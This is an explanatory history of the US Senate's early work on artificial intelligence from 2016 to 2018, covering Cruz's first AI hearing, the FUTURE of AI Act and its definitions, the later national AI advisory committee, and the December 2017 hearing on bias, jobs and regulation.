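# The US Senate and artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2018

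## What prompted the Senate's first AI hearing, and what was said there?

Between November 2016 and March 2019, a few US senators held the Senate's first hearings on artificial intelligence (AI), wrote its first AI bills and founded an AI caucus. They sometimes described AI as a threat to jobs, sometimes as a contest with China, and occasionally as a danger in itself.

The AI of 2016 was narrow AI, built for particular tasks such as translation or image recognition. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Horvitz (2016) attributed its rapid improvement to plentiful data, more computing power and better learning methods, above all deep neural networks. These networks learn patterns from examples through layers of connected variables. Skype could translate speech as people talked, and Tesla's cars used computer vision to help the driver. General AI, meaning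 AI at least as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks, did not exist.

On October 12, 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which made 23 policy recommendations, and a companion plan for federally funded research. Seven weeks later, a Senate subcommittee held the Senate's first hearing on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) cites the White House report as background, and reporters described the hearing as a follow-up to the report.

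Later events involve several terms of Senate procedure. At a hearing, invited witnesses testify and senators question them, but the hearing does not itself change any law. A new bill is sent, or referred, to a committee, and most bills go no further. A companion bill has the same or nearly the same text as a bill in the other chamber. Measures that would not pass alone are often added to the defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Congress can also create a federal advisory committee, a panel, usually of outside experts, that advises an agency but cannot regulate. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest, and it cannot pass or amend bills.

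### Was it the first?

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the subcommittee, said at the hearing on November 30, 2016 that it was the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence. His Senate office made a slightly narrower claim in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, calling it the first hearing "focused solely on" AI. Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, wrote only that the session "was billed as" the first.

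The narrower wording is safer. Six months earlier, on May 25, the Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both chambers and included Cruz, had held a hearing on a related subject, published as *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016). The full Commerce Committee had also held a hearing on self-driving cars in March 2016. If robots and driverless cars count as AI, Cruz was wrong. But neither hearing covered AI as a whole, so in that sense his claim holds.

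The choice of subcommittee probably mattered more than whether the hearing was the first. *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*, the Senate Commerce Committee's page on the subcommittee of that name, lists the National Science Foundation, NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology among the agencies its members oversaw, but does not list labor policy. This helps explain why a NASA scientist testified, why so much of the discussion was about research grants, and why nobody invited a labor economist.

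### Cruz's opening statement

Cruz compared AI to the internet and to three older breakthroughs: powered flight, Ford's assembly line and the Industrial Revolution. He repeated a suggestion that people may one day remember the internet mainly as the groundwork for AI. His examples of recent breakthroughs included self-driving cars, speech recognition and Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which had happened 19 years earlier.

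Cruz relied on forecasts to make the economic case for AI. The consulting firm Accenture had predicted in 2016 that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise labor productivity by up to 40 percent. Forrester, a market research firm, expected investment in AI to grow by more than 300 percent in 2017. Two witnesses also used Accenture's growth forecast. Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief technology officer, repeated that growth could double, and Andrew Moore (2016), dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, described the gain as perhaps two extra percentage points of annual growth. The hearing's most optimistic number therefore came from a single firm that sold AI services. Of the three speakers, only Moore accompanied the forecast with a warning that AI might worsen inequality and threaten many middle-income jobs. For the warning, he cited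 a news story about other Forrester research, which predicted that AI would eliminate 6 percent of jobs within five years.

Cruz then said that the United States led in AI, "but that could soon change." He quoted the *Wall Street Journal* on Chinese internet companies that wanted to compete head-to-head with American ones, and warned that ceding leadership to China, Russia or other governments could harm national security as well as the economy. He gave no evidence about Russia. Brockman offered more evidence of foreign competition, testifying that Chinese teams had won the top categories of a Stanford-led image recognition contest that year, South Korea had declared a billion-dollar AI fund, and Canada was investing too.

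Cruz's opening statement was about growth and rivalry. He said workplaces would "encounter new opportunities" but did not mention job losses, and he said Congress would have to consider privacy. Near the end, he spoke of "potential threats" without naming any. Other senators took up the rivalry in particular.

### Who testified, and what they wanted

The committee announced five witnesses and noted that the list might change. Four seem to have appeared. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing researchers in universities and industry, published a detailed account the same day. That account, *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), lists Horvitz, Moore, Brockman and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as the people who appeared. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) lists the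 same four, and Route Fifty also counted four. The fifth, Andrew Futreal, a cancer geneticist at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, almost certainly submitted testimony but did not appear, since his written statement is among the committee's documents. Cruz's office named all five, but as people Cruz had "invited." The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017), came out the following year.

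OpenAI in 2016 was a year-old nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as its chairs. Brockman brought three requests:

- Compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research, and keep paying for it.
  - The government had put about $1.1 billion of unclassified money into AI-related technology in 2015. Brockman cited Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, for evidence that the best level of basic research funding for society is two to four times what governments and companies actually spend.
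  - The National Science Foundation might allow better salaries on its academic grants, and the government might pay for work that brings lawyers or philosophers into the field.
- Measure progress in public, and hold contests.
  - In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a race for self-driving cars over 150 miles of desert, and the best entry managed seven. Three years later six of eleven teams finished a harder course through a mock city.
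  - The government should also monitor the field as a whole, forecast its progress and try to predict when significant applications would arrive.
- Coordinate between industry and government on safety, security and ethics.
  - Engineers had built the internet with security as an afterthought, Brockman wrote, and people were still paying for it. AI developers should not repeat the mistake.

The third request was by far the least demanding. Under it, Brockman recommended only that a White House subcommittee on machine learning meet with companies to follow the technology. The meetings would show companies what to monitor in their own work and give the government the data it needed to "calibrate policy responses." Brockman proposed no rule, test or license. The request for measurement may have had more to do with safety than it appeared to, since officials who cannot tell real progress from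 hype cannot know when to respond.

Brockman wrote that industry labs published everything they discovered, but he then described how Google's DeepMind had kept its applied work on data centers private. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) added that Apple had published no papers, and that none explained how IBM's Watson or Microsoft's Cortana worked. When senators turned to risks, Brockman told them the biggest was "that we lose the openness we have."

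Moore spoke mostly about the AI workforce. He told the senators that the country should retrain technologists who had fallen behind on AI and prepare a million students for the industry. CRA reported that he meant high-school students, while Engadget reported middle-school children, and the number doesn't appear in his written testimony. That testimony is mainly about the scarcity of experts. Moore estimated that a graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line, so companies were hiring away the professors who trained the graduates. His proposals included multiyear "star grants" to keep the top 100 researchers in universities, more graduate fellowships, and federal grand challenges on problems like rural opportunity. He also wanted new kinds of regulation, because he thought that without progress on rules for things like autonomous vehicles, American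 inventions would "take root abroad."

Horvitz raised more risks than any other witness. The committee had listed him as interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had set up that year to work on the ethics of the field, but he said he was speaking for Microsoft.

Horvitz raised concerns about transparency, bias and liability. Users would not trust a recommendation from a black box and would want to know why the system had made it. Courts already used predictive models to help judges decide on bail, he wrote, and a model trained on biased records could preserve and amplify that bias. He discussed liability in person but not in his written statement. If an intelligent system makes a mistake, the programmer, the user or the software might be at fault, and he had no answer as to which. The Register quotes him as saying that "things are unsettled in this space."

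In his written statement, Horvitz went further than the press noticed, warning of systems designed to influence people's beliefs without their knowing it and of attackers who plant false examples in training data. His formal recommendations were milder. He recommended research funding, access to government data, privacy protection, retraining, and perhaps one day industry standards on ethics, provided that the standards did not "impede innovation."

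Chien argued for public funding. NASA needed AI to explore the "nooks and crannies of the Solar System," he said, and companies had "no clear financial motive" to build it. He told the senators that an AI-controlled spacecraft had been photographing the Earth from orbit for a dozen years and that the Mars rovers used AI to navigate.

In the statement he sent, Futreal (2016) argued that the main obstacle to AI in medicine was the state of the data. Hospitals kept their records in incompatible systems built for billing, and the most useful details were buried in doctors' notes. He wanted data sharing with privacy safeguards so that doctors could compare a patient with similar patients treated before.

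No critic of the industry testified, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, sent the committee a prepared statement. EPIC's *Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the group urged senators to support "Algorithmic Transparency," which it considered essential to making AI accountable. At the time, EPIC was suing the Federal Aviation Administration over drone surveillance. Horvitz had also asked for transparency, which he thought especially important in government, but he wanted it mostly so that people would trust and use the systems, while EPIC wanted it as public policy so that someone could hold the operators to account. The difference mattered for systems like one Moore featured in his testimony, software that profiles people from their voices, including their physical appearance and surroundings. His colleagues had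 used it to help the Coast Guard find hoax callers.

### Skynet and the demon

Cruz asked the panel how concerned people should be about AI in general, then joked, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Cruz repeated the Skynet question in 2017. He also asked whether Musk was right to compare building AI to "summoning the demon." Brockman, who was on the panel, worked for an organization that Musk co-chaired.

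The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat. Horvitz said that nothing like Skynet was close to possible with current technology, and that Hollywood had contributed a good deal to the worry. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants," very good at searching the space people define for them but at nothing else. Brockman thought that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and preferred to work on questions that people could already answer.

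Brockman's range seems inconsistent with his written testimony, in which he described the field as already "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." He was probably using "general" in two senses. In the testimony, a general system is one with a suite of abilities that can solve many tasks and improvise when it gets stuck, which falls well short of equaling a person. Moore also wrote that deep learning created the potential to move beyond narrow AI. General AI would have seemed further away to a senator who heard only the spoken answers than to one who read the written statements.

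Nor did the witnesses treat the danger as a joke. By CRA's account all of them agreed that the time to start thinking about it was now, and Horvitz argued for imagining the worst outcomes in order to prevent them. Among the questions he thought worth early work, Route Fifty reports, was how to stop systems from changing their own programming. His written testimony describes some of the methods that researchers were trying:

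- verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will stay within set limits
- control theory, extended to give guarantees of safe operation at a chosen probability of failure
- failsafe design of the kind that other branches of engineering use
- systems that respond sensibly to situations their designers never thought of

Moore made the related point that traditional verification does not fully work on systems that keep learning, and he called for "a science of safety, dependability, and trust." Horvitz and Brockman both cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that Dario Amodei and colleagues had published that summer. Senators therefore heard a serious account of AI safety in 2016. It described safety as a research problem, and the witnesses wanted funding and meetings to address it.

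### Jobs

Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, was less easily satisfied. He cited an interview in which Musk predicted that robots would take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. According to Riley's *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*, Nelson asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" He reminded the panel that lost jobs had been a big topic in the presidential election three weeks earlier. Perhaps truck drivers "don't want to be trained to work on a computer," he said. Riley put the number of Americans in trucking jobs at 1.7 million. Gary Peters of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also wanted to make sure that workers were "not left behind," but he saw that driverless vehicles could make roads safer too. About 35,000 people died on American roads each year, and human error caused 94 percent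 of the crashes.

The witnesses proposed training, which Horvitz called urgent. Moore found it "interesting" that everyone worried about a lack of jobs when there was such a gap in AI skills. Training is a reasonable reply to a labor shortage, but it did not answer Nelson's question about what happens to people who cannot or will not retrain. Moore came closer in his written testimony, where he wrote that workers would not need a computer science degree and that AI could tailor courses to each of them. Horvitz at least raised the question of who would receive the wealth that AI produced, and left it for further study.

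Accounts differ on how much of the hearing was about jobs. Riley wrote that job creation dominated it. CRA, whose members depend partly on federal grants, reported a recurring call for basic research funding, and The Register's reporter described experts being grilled on how to keep the United States ahead. Cruz's opening and most of the written testimony fit the last two accounts better. But the toughest questions a senator asked the panel were about jobs, and the panel had the least to say in response.

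In May 2025 Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the full committee, which Cruz now chaired, at a hearing on how removing regulatory barriers could speed up American AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that Altman and the other executives urged a hands-off approach. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes an account in which Altman called mandatory government approval before a model's release "disastrous." Two years earlier, he had proposed a licensing agency. Brockman had not asked for regulation in 2016 either, but he had wanted the government to spend more on AI research, watch the technology closely and work with companies on safety.

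## What would the FUTURE of AI Act have done, and what became of it?

On December 12, 2017, a little over a year after Cruz's hearing, Senators Maria Cantwell (D-WA), Todd Young (R-IN) and Ed Markey (D-MA) introduced S. 2217, a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI. Its full name was the Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act, or FUTURE of AI Act. Representatives John Delaney (D-MD) and Pete Olson (R-TX), who already led an AI caucus in the House, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 4625, the same day.

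The bill's sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. In the joint announcement, which the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell published as *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), Cantwell called AI "an incredibly transformative force for growth and productivity." Young said it could "drastically boost our economy." Markey granted that AI might make goods and services cheaper to provide, but he warned of "potentially broad negative impacts on our workforce and our privacy." Delaney compared AI to the steam engine and the transistor and expected its effect to be positive overall. Young's own version of the announcement, *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), includes his remark about the economy but omits Markey's warning. No sponsor mentioned accidents or dangerous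 systems.

### The committee

The bill is mostly about how the committee would work. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed 19 voting members, with advice from the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and on its House counterpart:

- five from universities and other research organizations
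- six from private industry, at least one of them from a small business
- six from civil society, at least two of them from groups that defend civil liberties or civil rights
- two from labor organizations

Privacy and civil rights groups would have had a larger role under this arrangement than at Cruz's hearing, where EPIC could only submit a statement. Eight government bodies would also have had nonvoting seats, including the Departments of Labor and Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The list does not include the Defense Department or any intelligence agency, though the Secretary could have added them.

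The committee could have held hearings, set up subcommittees, and issued reports and guidelines. It would have met in person at least twice a year and remotely at least every two months. It would have had 540 days from enactment to report to the Secretary and Congress, and the Secretary would then have had 90 days to send Congress recommendations. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, the recommendations might not have arrived until September 2019.

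The bill provided no new money. The committee would have drawn on the Commerce Department's existing funds, and could have raised private donations to cover up to half of what it spent in a year. The bill did not bar AI companies from donating, so those with seats on the committee could have helped pay for it.

### What the committee would have studied

The bill sets four priorities:

1. a climate of investment and innovation that keeps the country competitive
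2. the changes that AI would bring to the workforce
3. unbiased development and use of AI
4. the privacy of individuals

The sponsors' announcements list the same four but put the workforce first and competitiveness third.

The committee would then have advised the Secretary on ten subjects:

- competitiveness, including public and private investment
- the workforce, including whether AI could quickly retrain the workers it displaced
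- education, mainly in science and mathematics
- ethics training for the people who build AI
- open sharing of data and research
- international cooperation and competition
- accountability, including who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law
- bias in machine learning
- opportunities in rural communities
- savings and efficiency in government

Horvitz had raised the question of liability in 2016, and Moore that of rural opportunity.

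A separate list of twelve study questions covers many of the same topics in more detail. The committee was to find out whether AI and robots would "displace or create jobs," and how to get the most from any gains. On bias, it was to look at the data developers use for training, diversity in AI development, and where people use the systems. It was to examine effects on privacy, and whether and how to build ethical standards into AI. It was also to study whether AI was outpacing the laws that protect consumers and, in some tension with that, how to modernize existing laws, including privacy laws, "to enable the potential" of AI.

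The bill also covers general AI, which is surprising for 2017. It defines general AI as "a notional future" system whose apparently intelligent behavior is at least as advanced as a person's across "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors." It also defines narrow AI, and the committee would have had to advise the Secretary on the development of both.

But the bill doesn't mention general AI again after that instruction. None of the ten subjects or twelve questions concerns accidents, loss of control or testing systems before release, and the word "safety" appears nowhere in the bill. The closest items are "potential harmful outcomes," which is listed under bias, and legal responsibility, which arises only after something has gone wrong. The committee could still have taken up safety, because the bill allowed it to study any other matter it thought appropriate. But the sponsors listed rural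 opportunity and government savings and left out safety, even though three witnesses had asked a Senate subcommittee for more work on it the year before.

### What counts as AI?

The bill's definition of AI has five parts, and a system needs to fit only one of them. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service (2018), which does research for members of Congress, noted that the government had no official definition of AI and quoted the one in these two bills. A later version of its report turned instead to the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018. Section 238(g) of that act has its own five-part definition, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. The two are very similar:

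| S. 2217 (December 2017) | Section 238(g) (August 2018) |
|---|---|
| (A) Systems that handle varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience | (1) Nearly the same, but the learning happens "when exposed to data sets" |
| Also in (A): such systems may be software, hardware or something "not yet contemplated," and may solve tasks that require human-like perception, planning and so on | (2) A separate part, covering any artificial system that solves tasks of this kind |
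| Also in (A): the more human-like a system is at its tasks, the more it uses AI | No equivalent |
| (B) Systems that think like humans, such as cognitive architectures and neural networks | (3) Systems "designed to think or act like a human," with the same two examples |
| (C) Systems that act like humans, such as those that can pass the Turing test | Merged into (3), without the Turing test |
| (D) Techniques, including machine learning, that seek to approximate a cognitive task | (4) The same, but "designed to" do so |
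| (E) Systems that act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals | (5) The same, but "designed to" do so |
| Separate definitions of general and narrow AI | No equivalent |

(A cognitive architecture is a software model of how a whole mind works. A machine passes the Turing test if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a person.)

The sentence about being human-like is the oddest part of the bill's definition. Read literally, it means that a program that does its task better by working in a less human way uses less AI than one that clumsily imitates a person. The first part of the definition is too broad, since a thermostat also copes with unpredictable conditions without much oversight.

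A more systematic critique came from Gerke and Feldman (2018), in *The Tricky Task of Defining AI in the Law*. They looked at this bill and two AI bills from 2018, and traced the definitions in all three largely to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts AI into systems that think humanly, think rationally, act humanly or act rationally. The Senate bill has a part for every category except thinking rationally. Gerke and Feldman objected to each category:

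- Thinking humanly or rationally
  - Nobody can prove that a machine thinks, so nobody could show that a system meets the definition.
  - The bill's own example is wrong. Neural networks may take their inspiration from brain cells, but what they do is "much closer to fitting a line to data" than to thought.
- Acting humanly
  - If this means behaving indistinguishably from a person, no system had managed it by 2018.
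  - If it means matching a person in one respect, a calculator qualifies.
- Acting rationally
  - A rational system picks the action with the best expected outcome. To check that it has done so, someone would have to know what the best outcome was.

They concluded that legislators might do better to write laws about something narrower, such as machine learning or algorithmic decisions.

These objections are sound, but they would have mattered little for S. 2217, because its definition would only have settled what a committee could discuss, and the committee had the power to revise it. Precision matters more in the defense act, where the definition applies to military programs and budgets. The words "designed to" help because an official can check what a system's builders were trying to do more easily than whether the system thinks. But the drafters also broadened the definition by making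 human-like tasks a separate part of it. In Aspen Digital's 2026 entry on section 238(g), Mark Dalton of R Street, a libertarian think tank, complains that the section has no thresholds, for instance for how much human oversight is "significant," and that vendors can use it to pass off ordinary software as AI. He adds that it became a template for later federal definitions.

The drafters of the defense act seem likely to have copied from Cantwell's bill or worked from a common draft, because the parts come in nearly the same order and share many phrases. Nobody seems to have documented either possibility. Gerke and Feldman trace the similar bills to the textbook, and a shared source could explain some of the overlap, though probably not whole phrases that match.

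### Reactions

The bill would have placed duties on the Commerce Secretary and the committee, but none on anyone who builds, sells or uses AI. A client note from the law firm Blank Rome, *Congress Takes Aim at the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless called it Congress's "first major step toward comprehensive regulation of the AI tech sector" and told AI developers to keep an eye on it. At most, the committee could have recommended legislation, which a later Congress might have passed. The firm also guessed that future laws would treat general and narrow AI differently, and found "plenty of ambiguity" in the definitions.

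At least one group that members of Congress consulted while drafting the bill was pleased that it did not regulate AI. Caleb Watney of R Street told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, in *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs*, that his organization had advised against a commission that could make its own rules. He argued that people knew so little about how AI would develop that any specific regulation was very unlikely to have its intended effect, and that a ban in the United States or Europe might push development elsewhere. However, he wanted tighter rules for the government's own use of AI, because a biased system does more damage when it helps decide who gets bail or a tax audit.

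Most of the bill's public supporters liked the idea of a national strategy. The Center for Data Innovation (2017), a think tank, welcomed the bill as a way for the country to "remain globally dominant in AI." Its director, Daniel Castro, testified at a Senate AI hearing the same day. In Cantwell's announcement, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the bill "very thoughtful and timely" and stressed that wise and inclusive policy requires expertise.

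EPIC's notice *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress* reported on the bill and on Senator Brian Schatz's plan for an independent AI commission, and repeated EPIC's call for algorithmic transparency. The "support" in the title refers to support from members of Congress, and EPIC did not endorse the bill in the notice. "Oversight" is also too strong a word for what Cantwell's committee would have done.

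### The bill's fate

The Senate referred S. 2217 to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (Congressional Record, 2017), and ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists no later action. The House referred its version to six committees, from Energy and Commerce to Foreign Affairs (U.S. House of Representatives, *Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2017). Neither bill became law.

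Cantwell, Young and Markey tried again on May 20, 2020, with S. 3771. Cantwell now spoke of cybersecurity, the workforce and consumer privacy in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Promote Development And Understanding*. Markey asked for attention to vulnerable and underrepresented groups, and Young repeated his 2017 statement word for word.

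This time business groups supported the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) declared its "strong support" the day before the committee took it up. BSA (2020), the software industry's trade association, praised it the next day, arguing that AI would reach its economic potential only if someone examined its unintended effects. The committee approved the bill with an amendment on July 22. By then the list of priorities had a fifth item, the use of AI in law enforcement and security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee*. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020) shows no later action. A House bill of the same name died in committee, according to LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020). Under that bill, the National Science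 Foundation would have set up a committee to advise the president.

In 2024 Cantwell and Young led a different bill with a similar name, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

### The committee that Congress did create

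Less than six months after the 2020 vote, Congress created an AI advisory committee through the National AI Initiative Act, part of the yearly defense authorization act that became law on January 1, 2021. The provision, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, has much in common with Cantwell's bill. The Commerce Secretary appoints the members, who advise on competitiveness, workers displaced by technology, and responsibility when an AI system violates the law. Both texts list the same four areas of government work that AI might improve: "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery." Given this much shared wording, the drafters very likely consulted Cantwell's bill.

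They also changed a lot:

- The committee advises the president and a White House office, not the Commerce Secretary, and much of its job is to review the National AI Initiative, a program of federal AI research and coordination.
- The law sets no number of members and no quotas. Labor organizations, which had two guaranteed seats in 2017, have none.
- The Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, among others, in setting up the committee.
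- Bias and privacy rights, two of the four priorities of 2017, appear by name only in the duties of a subcommittee on law enforcement.
- The committee must advise on "progress toward artificial general intelligence" and on whether the Initiative deals adequately with safety and security.

So the law, unlike the 2017 bill, addresses safety, but only narrowly. The members are to judge how well a research program handles safety, not how safe AI systems are.

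The law called for the committee's first report by January 1, 2022, but the committee wasn't established until April 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The first group had 27 members, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, eight more than Cantwell had proposed. They served three-year terms.

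The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Draft Agenda* (2025) for an online meeting on January 28, 2025, a week after Donald Trump returned to office, included a vote on a report of advice for the new administration. In March, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations for the new* (2025) reported that the committee had voted to finish such a report and would send it to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, and eventually to the White House. There has been little public sign of work since. The auditors still counted the committee among ten federal AI oversight and advisory groups that September. But NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on July 22, 2026, lists no upcoming meetings, has an open call for nominations, and offers a list of current members only on written request. The committee's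 future also depends on Congress. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January 2026 hearing, describes plans to consider reauthorizing the act that created the advisory committee.

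## What worried senators at the hearing of December 2017?

Cantwell, Young and Markey spoke at a Senate hearing on AI the same day they introduced their bill. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, chaired it for the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on communications, technology, innovation and the internet. The hearing notice, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Announces Hearing to Examine the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), announced a session on what AI could do for the economy and how to "ensure proper use," and the senators spent much of it on what could go wrong.

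Five witnesses testified:

- Cindy Bethel, a computer scientist at Mississippi State University, who was developing robots that scout buildings for police SWAT teams
- Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that runs the Center for Data Innovation
- Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade group BSA
- Dario Gil, IBM's vice president for AI and quantum computing
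- Edward Felten, a professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton University

Espinel represented BSA, an industry group, and Gil represented IBM, one of its members. Castro represented no company but opposed new regulation more firmly than either of them. No labor or civil rights group testified, and EPIC again could only submit a letter.

### What they raised

The printed transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), lists twenty senators as present. Eleven of them spoke.

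| Subject | Number | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and skills | 6 | Wicker, Young, Cruz, Peters, Jerry Moran (R-KS), Catherine Cortez Masto (D-NV) |
| Privacy | 4 | Wicker, Markey, Brian Schatz (D-HI), Tom Udall (D-NM) |
| Competitiveness | 3 | Wicker, Schatz, Cortez Masto |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | Wicker, Schatz, Cantwell |
| Bias and opaque systems | 2 | Wicker, Schatz |
| Self-driving cars | 2 | Peters, Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) |
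| General AI | 2 | Moran, Cruz |
| Weapons | 1 | Schatz |

A senator counts once for a subject if he or she discussed it as a matter of policy or asked about it, even in one sentence. Subjects mentioned only as examples, such as semi-autonomous vehicles by Wicker, don't count, and neither do written questions sent after the hearing. Competitiveness here means the United States' standing against other countries.

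The tally counts the senators who raised each subject and doesn't measure how much they cared about it. Wicker appears five times largely because his opening statement listed concerns. Cruz counts under jobs for a single remark about the risk of "dislocations," and Schatz counts under cybersecurity because he worried that someone could hack the algorithms in weapons. Some questions didn't fit any row, such as Markey's about net neutrality, which the Federal Communications Commission was to vote on two days later, and Udall's about "Grinch bots" that buy up popular toys for resale.

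All five witnesses urged the United States to keep its lead in AI, but only three senators raised foreign competition. Cruz, who had opened the 2016 hearing with a warning about China, named no rival this time. Castro complained in his written testimony that American debates focused too much on lost jobs and biased algorithms, and too little on the danger of falling behind.

Several of the less common subjects produced revealing answers:

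- Cybersecurity
  - Wicker asked whether an AI system could launch an attack without a person deciding to pull the trigger. Gil said it was possible. Felten replied that computer viruses already spread by themselves, so AI would only make them more adaptive. Espinel thought that the person who set up the system would still have made the decision.
  - Gil also warned that attackers could target AI models themselves and even extract data from them.
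- Privacy
  - Markey described Aristotle, a voice-controlled baby monitor that Mattel had canceled after an outcry. It would have used AI to help teach children.
  - Castro argued that AI could increase privacy, because people mind a clerk seeing their purchases more than a computer. Felten thought AI raised the stakes, since it improved both the uses of data that people like and those they don't.
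- Self-driving cars
  - Blumenthal asked how far computer error would replace human error. Bethel answered that people still coped better with erratic drivers, and that a car able to drive itself all the time was not realistic soon.
- Weapons
  - Schatz asked who was deciding how the military would use autonomous weapons, and suggested defense contractors or procurement officers. Felten said the question needed a national policy "at the highest levels," but didn't say who was deciding it at the time.

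### Did AI need its own rules?

Felten told the subcommittee that there was "no need to create special regulations just for AI at this time." He argued that in regulated industries, existing rules already protected the public, and regulators needed only to adapt them. New rules could even allow more activity, as the Federal Aviation Administration was trying to do for commercial drones. Wicker asked whether anyone on the panel disagreed, and nobody did.

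Felten still wanted someone to hold AI systems to account. In his written testimony, he explained why publishing a system's code and data would not be enough. The code and data may contain trade secrets or personal information, and computer science theory shows that no inspection beforehand can reveal everything a system will do. He preferred a method from safety engineering, in which a developer would state which safety or fairness properties a system has, and under what conditions, then support the claim with design reviews, tests and monitoring. He did not propose a law to require this.

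Castro went further, arguing that policymakers should deal with risks as they arose, or let the market do so, instead of making developers prove a technology safe first. His main example of what to avoid was the European Union's new data protection law, due to take effect in May 2018, which he said would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions and to human review. He thought the business model of lending money entirely through AI would fail if every rejected applicant could appeal to a person, because the lender would have to employ people to hear the appeals. He asked for "fewer cops and more sandboxes," where companies can try out products under lighter rules.

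Gil seemed less alarmed. He wrote that doctors who use AI might have to explain a diagnosis for regulatory and liability reasons, that IBM was working on more explainable algorithms, and that Europe would soon require explanations. Bethel had asked for "a light regulatory touch," but when Udall pressed her about personal data, she said some regulation might be necessary.

Schatz accepted that the country should compete and thought the steps to do so were fairly straightforward. He objected to Castro's apparent assumption that the aim was to "race as fast as we can in all sectors without regard to consequences." In agriculture and health care, he saw more data as almost purely good. He called defense "a little tricky" and policing "extremely tricky." He said nobody in the Senate was proposing European-style rules, but he insisted that the government should not buy or use an AI system it cannot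 explain, especially one that makes decisions about citizens' lives.

He also feared that data could fix old injustices in place, and he described how this might happen in policing:

1. A police department's records show where officers have found crime before. Schatz's example was Ferguson, the Missouri city where a police shooting had set off protests in 2014.
2. A program trained on those records predicts more crime in the same place.
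3. The department sends officers there, and they find more crime.
4. The new cases go into the records, and the program repeats its prediction with more data behind it.

Schatz stressed that the prediction "works every time." Police records measure the crime that police find, which depends on where they look. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but past records put 60 percent of it in one and 40 percent in the other. If the department divides its patrols 60 to 40, and officers find crime in proportion to the number of patrols, the new records will show the same split and never correct the mistake. If the department sends most of its patrols to the higher-ranked district, the gap will grow.

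Gil answered that researchers were working on predictions that don't use information the law forbids. But Schatz asked how anyone would know what a vendor had put into a secret program: "how do we even know?" Espinel recommended better training for developers, more diverse teams, more research, and quick repairs when someone discovers bias. None of these would let a city look inside a product it had bought. Later in the hearing, she opposed any rule that would make companies give the government their source code or algorithms.

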